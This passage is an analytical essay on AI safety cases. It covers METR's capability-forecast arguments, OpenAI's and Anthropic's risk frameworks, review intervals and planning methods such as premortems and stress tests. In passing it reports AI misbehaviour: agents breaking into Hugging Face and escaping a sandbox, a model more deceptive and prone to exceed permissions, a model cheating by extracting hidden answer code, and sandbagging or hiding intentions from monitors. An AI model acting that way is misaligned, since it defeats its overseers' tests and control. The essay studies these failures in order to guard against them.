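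Dependence has the opposite effect on safeguards that back each other up, because it makes them more likely to fail together. If two safeguards each fail 5% of the time and either one is enough to prevent harm, both fail in 0.25% of cases when they are independent. If something disables both in 4% of cases, they fail together about 16 times as often. A model's ability to recognise tests could be such a common cause, since the model might pass its alignment tests and also avoid revealing its intentions to a monitor. Before correcting for dependence, a developer therefore has to know whether it needs all of its claims to be true or only one of them.

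The 77% is the probability that all the premises are true. If the logic is valid, the probability that the system is safe is at least 77%. It could be higher, because a system can be safe even if one of the reasons given for its safety is wrong.

Even so, small doubts add up quickly. The seven-day fragment has seven parts, counting its side-claims, and Barrett and colleagues calculate that each would have to be 99.3% certain for the fragment to reach 95%. A full safety case is far larger. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can reach such certainty, particularly for claims about the future, but note that several different arguments for the same claim could help.

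Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say that the absolute values mean little and recommend using them only for comparisons. Most practitioners are more sceptical. In a study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 interviewees viewed such numbers negatively and only one viewed them positively.

Comparisons are enough to decide which doubt to work on first. In the seven-day argument, removing all doubt about detection would raise confidence from 43% to 72%, compared with 54% for the shutdown and 48% for the revision. Barrett and colleagues also consider how likely the defeater is to be right, whether it threatens the logic of the case, and how much work it would take to resolve. If fixing detection took ten months and fixing the shutdown procedure took one, the developer should probably start with the procedure.

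### The charge of confirmation bias

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod Review (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that a competent safety case would have identified the danger. BAE Systems, which had done most of the work on the aircraft's actual safety case in the preceding years, left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified". The people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because Nimrods had been flying since 1969. Haddon-Cave concluded that the case had become a paperwork exercise and proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases".

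Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the safety case format encourages confirmation bias. Someone whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will usually find some. She thinks engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, as traditional hazard analysis does.

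Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, makes a related objection to AI safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" (they make people's beliefs less accurate) and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead.

Feakins and colleagues accept that the danger is real and call the result "paper safety". They blame the habit of writing AI safety cases only after training, rather than the format itself. Starting the safety case at the design stage would mean collecting evidence about risks throughout development, which is close to what Greenblatt wants.

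The Nimrod example partly supports them, because its safety case came more than thirty years after the aircraft entered service. Starting early also makes doubts easier to act on. Before training, a developer can respond to a doubt by choosing different data, but in the week before a launch it can only delay. But at every stage the developer wants its model to succeed, so starting earlier doesn't remove the bias Leveson described.

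Feakins and colleagues also criticise AI researchers for proposing to review risk cases alongside safety cases, since the Ministry of Defence and others have considered the idea and rejected it. They don't say why it was unsuitable, so the rejection is only weak evidence that the idea would fail for AI.

Barrett and colleagues concede more to the critics. They call writing a safety case an example of motivated reasoning, and rather than try to eliminate the developer's bias, they would set someone else's against it. A defence lawyer can be partial because a prosecutor argues the other side. Similarly, the team that writes the case would first look for holes itself, then face challengers from elsewhere in the company, and finally face outsiders. As evidence that this can work, Barrett and colleagues cite an external review that found a risk of inadvertent launch in a missile defence system.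 One reviewer attributed the finding partly to not being strongly biased towards confirming that the system was safe.

This is the better reply, because it deals with the motive as well as the timing. It fits the earlier finding that students ignored their own worst cases while observers took them seriously. But a court also has a judge, and the prosecutor sees the evidence, whereas a developer usually decides what its challengers can see and whether they have won. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, the company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that it had failed to do its job properly.

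Developers can act on unwelcome results. OpenAI recently cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its staff found the model more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed its permissions, as Zvi recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. However, Altman said that the model wouldn't have been good for users, so commercial and safety reasons both favored cancelling. The decision doesn't show what OpenAI would do if they conflicted.

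### What the companies' documents cover

In 2024 Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for future models. It said a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages and should ideally put an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe. Its 2025 policy called for an "affirmative case" about models that pursue misaligned goals. As quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, the policy required Anthropic to identify the most immediate risks and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. Leveson's criticism applies to this wording, which presupposes a favourable answer. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

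The research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covers a scenario where AI speeds up the company's own research enough to call for stronger protection. METR's objection to the survey behind the report's conclusion is an undermining defeater, because it showed that Anthropic hadn't supported the conclusion, not that the conclusion was false. Anthropic had let METR review the section, so an outsider did challenge the case, but only after the company had reached its conclusion.

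OpenAI has published more about how it handles failures, in documents with different scopes.

| OpenAI document | Failures it provides for | Left out or accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Severe harm through biological and chemical, cyber or self-improvement capabilities | Persuasion handled elsewhere; sandbagging only a research topic |
| Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Severe risks from models released to the public | Internal use, except in some cases where a model might get around oversight |
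| Training guidelines, September 2026 | Cheating in training, recognising tests, escaping sandboxes, unanswered alarms | Internal use and release left out; less rigour than in aviation accepted for now |
| Risk management post, November 2026 | Failure of any one layer of protection, from training to release | Alignment not yet reliable enough to prevent harm by itself |

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves a clear gap in its treatment of sandbagging. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Sandbagging didn't meet these criteria in 2025. But it is dangerous because it spoils the measurement of other capabilities, so a safety case for any tracked risk has to address it as a defeater, however OpenAI categorizes it.

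OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers externally deployed models and only some of the risks from internal use. In July, before any release, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI later told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

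The September guidelines concern this earlier stage. They appeared eight days after the escape that led to OpenAI's 11-day pause, based on the 20 September date in IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

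The guidelines contain a version of Barrett and colleagues' internal challenger. Once the case is ready, someone other than its author looks for holes and assesses the risk independently in a "dissent report", and the training team has to respond. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that the case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them can veto the run, which in effect makes them its risk owners. OpenAI also needs a plan ready to pause every affected run at once if someone finds a new problem that might invalidate the case, such as a security flaw.

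OpenAI also wants to use performance reviews to hold the senior leader in charge of a run accountable for the safety case and any incident. That gives the leader a reason to take the dissent report seriously, but perhaps also to play down problems nobody else has noticed. Much depends on how independent the dissenter is. Zvi thinks the guidelines would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully implemented them, but he isn't sure they would be enough.

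The guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extended the approach to those stages and described safety cases as a process the company had already introduced. OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring during training, and more on alignment and system-level controls once a model has wider access. According to IT之家, it can also stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. This limits the harm after an attack is detected, but doesn't shorten the time it goes unnoticed.

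OpenAI says that if one layer fails, others help prevent or limit the harm. That works best if the layers fail for different reasons. Monitoring depends partly on the model revealing its intentions in its written reasoning, so a misaligned model that hid them would weaken two layers at once.

Outside groups are now testing some of these assumptions. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research, which will have six people working inside the company for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi lists Apollo's four claims: that training did not reward subversion (working covertly against the developer), that strong tests don't elicit it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that it would be visible in their reasoning. The claim about internal use depends heavily on the one about reasoning, because finding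 no attempts is poor evidence that there were none if models can subvert their developer without leaving visible signs.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect what readers can conclude. Zvi welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

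Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that every company should have to show adequate safeguards whenever its models are about to pass a set limit on capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the test for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the models, since OpenAI finds this harder as capabilities grow. Altman and Brockman also consider that a fully aligned system could escape human control because people can no longer understand what it does, a failure that an argument from alignment alone would miss. The proposal leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would have, so each developer still decides which residual risks to accept.

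## Safety cases that rest on a capability forecast

A safety case has to stay true until its next review. Meanwhile, the developer trains new models and builds better tools for its existing ones, and users learn to get more out of both. An argument that a system is too weak to cause a catastrophe therefore contains a forecast, even if the forecast is unstated. METR stated its forecast explicitly in November 2025, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI's models stayed below METR's worst case for the six months the forecast covered. By June 2026, however, METR's measurements were too uncertain to support the same argument.

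Developers know that their test results go out of date. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of one attempt to elicit a model's abilities as a lower bound on those abilities. In its system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI said it expected its models to cross the company's "High" threshold for cybersecurity soon. Nine months later, it had preliminary evidence that Astra might reach "Critical", the next level up. A safety case written for a product's release can also come late, because companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

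### METR's argument about OpenAI's next models

METR looked at two developments that could lead to AI systems taking control from people. The first is that AI might make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or set off a rapid acceleration in some other way. The second, which METR calls rogue replication, is that AI agents might get the money and computers they need to run without humans, and keep them while evading shutdown.

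In August 2025 METR found that further "incremental" development beyond GPT-5 was very unlikely to lead to either. Incremental meant an improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. On METR's tasks at the time, that was from 94 to 138 minutes, or about half a doubling. The claim had no expiry date, because someone had to measure the next model to find out whether it was covered. METR later acknowledged the circularity and switched to calendar time. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) had already warned that extending the approach would take considerable work as models rapidly improved.

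The November argument covers six months. METR first checked that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was on the existing trend. The model's 50% time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. METR then projected the trend and asked whether a model at the top of the projected range could do either of the dangerous things.

To find the top of that range, METR resampled its data many times, and each sample gave a slightly different horizon for the model and growth rate for OpenAI's models. METR also started the projected growth 60 days before the release, in case OpenAI already had an equally capable model by then. It then took the 97.5th percentile of the results, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Because there are other reasonable ways to do the calculation, it used 20 hours as its final limit.

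This allowed generously for fast progress. With the head start, the horizon would have to double about every 90 days to go from 2 hours 42 minutes to 13 hours 25 minutes by mid-April, compared with a long-run doubling time of seven months.

METR argued that a 20-hour horizon was too short to be dangerous, but did not say what horizon would be. A model with a 20-hour horizon would fail at least half the time on tasks that take an expert longer than that, such as rebuilding a Flash video game just by playing with it. METR expected the model's 80% horizon to be about four times shorter, so it would fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks. Agents also do worse outside tests. Some that could solve hour-long coding problems made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

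The need for people to check the AI's work also makes a tenfold speed-up harder to reach. If checking a piece of code takes 15% of the time a person would have taken to write it, the work can go at most 1/0.15, or 6.7, times as fast, even if the AI writes the code instantly. METR thought that checking code in detail would take more than 10% of the writing time in at least some areas. In those areas, a tenfold speed-up is impossible until people can trust the AI enough to check much less.

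The argument also needed information that only OpenAI had.

| What OpenAI told METR | Why the argument needs it |
|---|---|
| It had not suppressed relevant abilities or trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Otherwise low scores might not mean low ability |
| The model's abilities fitted the growth in effective training compute | A jump would suggest a break in the trend |
| It knew of no contrary evidence and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically | Otherwise the true horizon might be much longer |
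| It did not rely on the model for critical safety work, and people oversaw its security-critical work | Otherwise the model could tamper with the evidence |
| Confidential details about the assumptions behind the 20-hour limit | Otherwise the limit might be too low |

METR didn't verify these statements independently. Several of them address defeaters, such as sandbagging, that no test available to METR could rule out. If one of the statements was false, the conclusion could be wrong even if METR did all its own work correctly.

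The whole projection also assumes no exceptional breakthrough in algorithms and no unusually large increase in compute, and METR said it couldn't rule out either. OpenAI would probably know about either one months before METR did. A developer that adopts an argument like this one should therefore have to report any change that violates these assumptions, and METR hoped to work with developers on catching such changes early.

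### How the projection compares with 2026

| Estimate | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Trend from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, doubling every 4 to 7 months | April 2026 | 4 to 6 hours |
| METR's worst case for OpenAI | April 2026 | 13 hours 25 minutes |
| METR's limit for OpenAI | May 2026 | 20 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, measured (corrected in March) | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-5.4, measured | April 2026 | about 5.7 hours |
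| GPT-5.6 Sol, measured with cheating counted as failure | June 2026 | 11.3 hours |

OpenAI's models seem to have stayed close to the trend, though the figure for GPT-5.4 comes from an AI-generated news item credited to Smith and deserves little weight. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) also used a different set of tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the 20-hour limit by the same proportion gives 31 hours, which makes the projection look safer still, though METR's correction in March reduces that by up to a fifth.

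Anthropic's progress was much faster. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its tracker on 20 February 2026. Even with a doubling time of four months, the trend from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reaches only about 4.6 hours by that date, or about 7 hours on the new tasks. METR's corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours. If Anthropic had relied on a safety case that used the trend as its limit, it would have had to rewrite the case after three months. METR's 20-hour limit would have lasted longer, at least on the central estimate. But from May, nobody could have used METR's tasks to check that limit, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

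The difficulty was foreseeable in November. METR had estimated the longest horizon its tests could measure by considering a hypothetical agent that matched the best result any model had achieved on each task. That agent's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes with seven doubtful tasks excluded. The 20-hour limit may therefore always have been too long for those tests to confirm.

Measurement error can make a safety case look stronger or weaker than it is. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tried other reasonable ways of fitting the success curve. For recent models, these lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%, which is reassuring, but raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A longer 80% horizon weakens the claim that agents are unreliable on day-long tasks, which METR had partly relied on.

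Another part of the argument weakened within months. In November METR had cited its early-2025 study, which found little or no benefit from AI for experienced programmers. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) says that study's method is no longer reliable. Some programmers refused to take part in the follow-up, or kept some of their work out of it, because they expected AI to speed up that work. The follow-up data therefore probably understate the benefit, and a safety case that still cited the early-2025 study as evidence would have become too reassuring.

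GPT-5.6 Sol followed in June. METR (2026) caught it cheating more often than any other public model tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
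| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the same choice had changed the estimate only from about 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes. In June, METR didn't consider any of its figures robust. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, citing other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

The trend is weak evidence here. In November, METR used a measurement to check that the model was on trend before extending the trend. In June, it relied partly on the trend to decide what the model could do. The trend would not have shown a breakthrough by OpenAI that spring, so only OpenAI's benchmark scores could have revealed one.

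A limit on the time horizon also doesn't cover every danger. In February and March 2026, while the November argument still applied, METR assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that these agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission, though not very robust ones. This doesn't contradict the November report, which set aside sabotage inside AI companies, but a reader who remembered only that takeover risk was "very low" could easily have missed that exclusion. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face two months after the six months covered by the November argument ended.

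### How often to review

Suppose a model has a 4-hour horizon and a developer decides that 40 hours would be dangerous. (The 40-hour level is illustrative; METR has set no such level.) The horizon has to grow tenfold, which takes 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10). That takes 23 months if it doubles every 7 months, 13 months if it doubles every 4 months and just under 10 months if it doubles every 89 days.

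The developer can't wait that long to look again, because the 4 hours might be an underestimate and a response takes time. The longest safe gap between reviews is

t = T · log₂(D / kH) − L

where T is the doubling time, D the dangerous horizon, H the measured horizon, k the factor by which the measurement might be too low, and L the time the developer needs in hand. METR's intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, so k is 2. For L, the table uses five months: METR's two months for models that exist before anyone outside can measure them, and an assumed three months to put stronger safeguards in place.

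| Doubling time | Time from 4 to 40 hours | If the true starting point is 8 hours | Longest gap between reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 23 months | 16 months | 11 months |
| 4 months | 13 months | 9 months | 4 months |
| 89 days | 10 months | 7 months | under 2 months |

From the slowest pace to the fastest, the time to danger falls to a little under half, but the gap between reviews falls to about a sixth. The five months for early models and safeguards stay the same however fast AI improves, so they use up most of a short margin. A developer that could strengthen its safeguards in one month instead of three would gain two months in every row.

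The data aren't enough to determine which row to use. METR's estimate of the doubling time depends on the starting date, and Epoch AI says it can't estimate the growth rate precisely.

A fixed review interval also becomes less safe as the margin shrinks. With a four-month doubling time and the same allowances, reviewing every six months is enough only while the measured horizon is below about 3 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had passed that level by the end of 2025. Reviews would have to become more frequent as models approached the danger level. Once a model was within five months of it, the developer would already need to be strengthening safeguards.

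A 40-hour alarm would also have been useless with METR's Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, because none of them is longer than 30 hours. A developer using them would have to set the alarm at a level the tasks can still measure, such as 16 hours. That is only two doublings from 4 hours, so the alarm would go off after 14 months, 8 months or just under 6 months, depending on the doubling time.

### Events that should trigger a review

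Setting a date for review is a crude substitute for checking whether anything has changed. In a dynamic safety case, the author also names indicators in advance and revises the argument when one crosses a set threshold. For METR's November argument, these could have included a horizon above the projected range, a jump in OpenAI's training compute, or a change in any of OpenAI's statements.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that 9 of 12 companies' policies covered when or how often to evaluate models. The policies of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA did not.

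OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for reviewing safety reports on a schedule and updating them when circumstances change. When OpenAI accepts a model's residual risk, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions that might invalidate them. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, it updates its safety report if it has good grounds to think that something has materially undermined those reasons. The framework's examples are further training that changes a model's abilities, riskier use inside OpenAI's own systems and a serious incident. OpenAI also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, and it may run lighter tests in between.

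A six-month interval would be short enough in the first row of the table above but too long in the other two. The triggers could make up for that if they work. However, OpenAI doesn't consider the six-monthly update necessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable model is due within a month. The first exception requires a test that could detect a change. The last depends on a developer's prediction of its own schedule, the kind of prediction people most often get wrong.

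Some indicators measure a danger more directly than a time horizon does. A developer worried that AI will speed up AI research, for example, can look for the speed-up itself. Anthropic does some of this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the company's February argument relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Outsiders can't use unpublished monitoring to check whether a trigger has been reached. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for how far AI has automated research and whether human oversight is keeping up, because benchmarks may not reflect either.

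Incident counts are harder to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had found GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and hiding misbehaviour, since this suggested OpenAI would also catch worse behaviour. METR would be more worried if a later model showed far fewer problems, because it might have learned to avoid detection. A rule that requires a review only when incidents rise would miss such a model, so a sharp unexplained fall should trigger a review too.

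### What a slowdown changes

An argument from inability holds for longer if there is a real slowdown. Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, halving the growth of compute doubles the doubling time. If the doubling time rises from 7 months to 14, the horizon takes 47 months instead of 23 to grow from 4 hours to 40. With the same allowances, the longest gap between reviews rises from 11 months to 28.

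A developer shouldn't extend the life of its safety case by the full length of a pause, since a one-year pause in Gan's scenario delays the most advanced capabilities by only about five months. The developer would also need to keep checking its existing models, because better tools and prompts can reveal new abilities after training has finished.

The more dangerous mistake is to extend a safety case because of a slowdown that exists only in the tests. Suppose a company's models have a 12-hour horizon that doubles every four months, but its tests can't measure horizons above 16 hours. After a year the true horizon is 96 hours and the tests show 16. A reviewer who trusted the tests would calculate a doubling time of 29 months and expect the models to reach 40 hours in another three years. The models would actually have passed 40 hours five months before the review.

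METR has avoided this mistake by saying openly where its measurements stop being reliable. But a developer with a product to sell may prefer to read a flat line as good news. Before lengthening the gap between reviews, the developer should have to show the slowdown on tests that its models still often fail, or point to a cause, such as a fall in the compute it uses for research. If it can do neither, it should find harder tests and keep the old review date.

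### Planning for the forecast or for the fast tail

A developer has to decide which doubling time to prepare for. Preparing for the central forecast takes fewer resources, but the safeguards will be late if progress is faster than expected. If the developer prepares instead for the fast tail, the fastest and least likely part of the range, the safeguards will usually be in place earlier than needed.

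Suppose, with invented probabilities, that the doubling time has a 30% chance of being 7 months, a 50% chance of being 4 months and a 20% chance of being 89 days. The model then becomes dangerous after 23, 13 or 10 months, respectively. If the developer has its safeguards ready by month 10 instead of month 13, it has an 80% chance of adding three months of unnecessary protection and a 20% chance of avoiding being three months late. The earlier date is better if a month of lateness is more than four times as bad as a month of unnecessary protection.

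In general, the developer should be ready by the date when the chance that the danger has arrived reaches

p = E / (E + L)

where E is the cost of being a month early and L now stands for the cost of being a month late. METR's use of the 97.5th percentile leaves a 2.5% chance that the horizon is higher, which would be the right choice if lateness were 39 times as costly. But METR's percentile excluded breaks in the trend, so the real chance was higher.

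If a developer adds safeguards too early, monitoring takes compute away from research, and restricting a harmless model loses customers. Adding them too late can be far worse because some of the damage is permanent. A developer can drop an unnecessary safeguard within weeks, but it can't recall a stolen model. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, which amounts to planning for unusually fast progress. Participants in CSET's workshop disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration was, but the report recommends preparing for one now.

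Recent experience is another reason to leave a larger margin. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member reports that predictions for 2026 made on 14 January already seemed much too conservative about software engineering by the following month. AI forecasts have also overestimated progress, so the main reason to plan for the fast tail is that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early.

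Planning for the worst case fails when nobody knows what the worst case is. In METR's June results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the upper end of the interval under standard scoring was 40 hours, twice the November limit, before any allowance for further progress. With cheating attempts excluded, it was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. If the model may already be past the danger level, more frequent reviews can't make an argument from inability hold, and the developer has to make a different argument or hold the model back.

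METR has since changed what it asks developers to show. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers alignment, control and the acceleration of AI research. Assessing control means asking whether a company's agents could get away with serious harm, which matters even if nobody can measure the agents' time horizon. Such assessments still go out of date. In its February and March assessment, METR expected that within months agents would be able to make rogue deployments substantially more robust, and it ran a second assessment between August and October.

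## Recording assumptions and stress-testing them

METR could tell when its argument about OpenAI's models no longer held because it had written down the argument's assumptions. In the early 1990s, planners at RAND built a method around such lists, and bank supervisors have their own ways of testing plans against bad outcomes. When people ran similar tests on AI forecasts, they found that some of the largest uncertainties came from the assumed shape of growth and the definition of success, and a published range may not account for either.

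### Load-bearing assumptions

RAND's method grew out of Army 21, a US Army exercise that looked up to 30 years ahead. The Army had been extrapolating trends into a likely future. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) argue that extrapolation works in stable times but can go seriously wrong when no single future is very likely. They start from an existing plan and identify its assumptions.

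Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning* calls an assumption load-bearing if the plan's success depends heavily on it, and vulnerable if some plausible event could make it false within the period the plan covers. A large plan may contain hundreds of assumptions, but planners only need to work on those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.

For each of these assumptions, planners choose a signpost, an event or threshold that would show the assumption is failing. They also look for shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. In Dewar's example of an unreliable car, taking it to the garage is a shaping action and arranging to borrow the neighbour's car is a hedging action. Suppose an AI developer assumes that its monitoring will be ready before its model can do serious harm. Hiring more engineers to finish the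 monitoring would be a shaping action, and preparing to restrict the model to a few trusted customers would be a hedging action.

Planners look for hedges by writing a scenario in which one of their plan's assumptions has already failed. Such a scenario is tailored to the plan, while a ready-made one may not fit it. For example, none of the British government's five AI scenarios includes a plateau, but this method would have required a department to write a plateau scenario if its plan relied on continued progress.

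The hardest assumptions to list are the ones planners don't know they are making. Late in 2000, Dewar's team told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company's plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue. He was surprised but agreed to examine a downturn, which began before the company had finished examining it. Plans also create new assumptions. A developer that responds to a dangerous capability by monitoring the model's written reasoning is now assuming that this reasoning will reveal the model's intentions.

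Dewar and colleagues say a signpost must be unambiguous and not the result of a deliberate attempt to mislead. They were writing for an army, but the warning applies well to AI because a sandbagging model can keep its test score below the alarm threshold.

There is little proof that the method improves plans. Dewar and colleagues admit that nobody can show this in the short term, or from one plan without a rival plan to compare it with. They judge the method by whether planners find it useful, which is a weak standard. The better argument for a written list is that outsiders can add to it. According to Dewar, newcomers find some of the most critical hidden assumptions by noticing that something obvious is missing.

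### Premortems

A premortem is a quick way to find such gaps. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the method. The leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure. They read these out one at a time, starting with the project manager, who later uses the list to strengthen the plan. In a premortem for a military software project, someone who had said nothing at the long kickoff meeting pointed out that an algorithm would take hours to run on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

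The premortem is based on a 1989 study of "prospective hindsight" by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. People who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Klein describes this as a 30% increase in the ability to identify reasons correctly, but Collins points out in *The premortem* that the researchers didn't assess the quality of the reasons. The extra reasons a team lists may therefore be bad ones.

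Collins also summarises a 2016 experiment that did assess quality. Gallop and Bischoff gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to identify risks, either by brainstorming or by a premortem. A panel of experts found that the premortem teams identified more risks that were both creative and plausible. The premortem teams were also better at finding the rare, serious problems that had unexpectedly arisen in the real project on which the exercise was based.

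Premortems also lower confidence. In a 2010 experiment, 178 students assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak, and the premortem reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. Newby-Clark and colleagues, by contrast, found that students ignored their own worst cases. The results may differ because the students in the 2010 experiment were assessing a plan that wasn't their own. Lower confidence also helps only if people were too confident before.

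The best evidence on people's own plans comes from *Improving Planning* (Peabody, 2017), in which 52 army cadets worked in teams on six field exercises. The cadets committed fewer fouls and fixated less when they used a premortem than when they used the standard military review, and they took no longer. Compared with asking for a worst case, premortems produced more reasons in one of Peabody's experiments, but there was no significant difference in another. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found no significant difference in confidence between people who did a premortem alone and those who did it in groups, though a study of only 43 students could easily have missed one. Practitioners are more enthusiastic. The contractors' association EFCOG reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years at Savannah River, an American nuclear site, and concluded strongly in their favour, but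 it was judging its own members' practice.

A premortem can also be awkward to record. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing about the US government, warn that leaks can undermine a strategy and that participants may use the exercise to weaken it. They therefore ran theirs quietly and kept no written record. An AI developer worried about leaks or lawsuits has the same incentive to keep no record, but then it can't address the participants' doubts in its safety case. The developer could record each doubt without naming the person who raised it.

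### Four ways to test a conclusion

The simplest way to test a conclusion once its assumptions are recorded is to change one input and keep the others fixed. For example, if the time horizon starts at Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles every four months, it reaches 167 hours in May 2027. With a doubling time of 89 days, it reaches 167 hours in January 2027, and with seven months, in May 2028. This test shows how much the doubling time matters, but it doesn't show what happens if the starting point is wrong too.

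Sampling all inputs together, often called Monte Carlo simulation, tests combinations of their values. A computer normally draws thousands of random values for each input, but nine cases are enough to show how the method works.

| Months from February 2026 to a 167-hour horizon | Start at 5 hours | Start at 12 hours | Start at 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 89 days | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Doubling every 4 months | 20 | 15 | 5 |
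| Doubling every 7 months | 35 | 27 | 9 |

If each input has a 50% chance of taking its middle value and a 25% chance of taking each extreme, and the inputs are independent, the date has a 19% chance of falling after 2027. But the inputs probably aren't independent, because if METR overestimated a recent model's horizon, it probably also overestimated the recent growth rate. In the extreme case where a low start always comes with slow growth and a high start with fast growth, the chance of a date after 2027 rises to 25%, and the slowest outcome becomes four times as likely.

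Bank supervisors, rather than the banks, choose a severe scenario and test whether each bank would survive it. Nobody has to estimate how likely the scenario is. In 2025, the US Federal Reserve told large banks to assume that unemployment rose to 10% and house prices fell by a third.

A regulator could stress-test a developer's safety plan. Suppose the developer's current model has a measured time horizon of 4 hours that could really be 8, the danger level is 40 hours, and stronger safeguards are due in eight months. Starting from 8 hours, with a doubling time of four months, the developer's models would reach the danger level just after month nine, so the plan works. The regulator then tells the developer to assume an 89-day doubling time and a three-month delay to the safeguards. The models now reach the danger level around month seven, but the safeguards aren't ready until month eleven.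 The developer has to show how it would handle the four-month gap, perhaps by withdrawing the model.

The last test, a reverse stress test, works backwards from failure. British supervisors have required banks to run these tests since the financial crisis by identifying what would make their business unviable. For the developer, failure means the danger arrives before month eight. Going from 8 hours to 40 takes 2.3 doublings, so the plan fails if the horizon doubles faster than about every 105 days. METR had already measured a faster pace, with its January figure putting the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. This is easy to overlook when planning around the central forecast of a four-month doubling time.

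### What sampling can't test

All four tests can leave the model itself unquestioned. Epoch AI's 2023 forecast of transformative AI (AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution) shows the problem. Each run of the simulation draws values for spending, chip performance, algorithmic progress and the compute required, and then finds the first year in which

A · I · F > T

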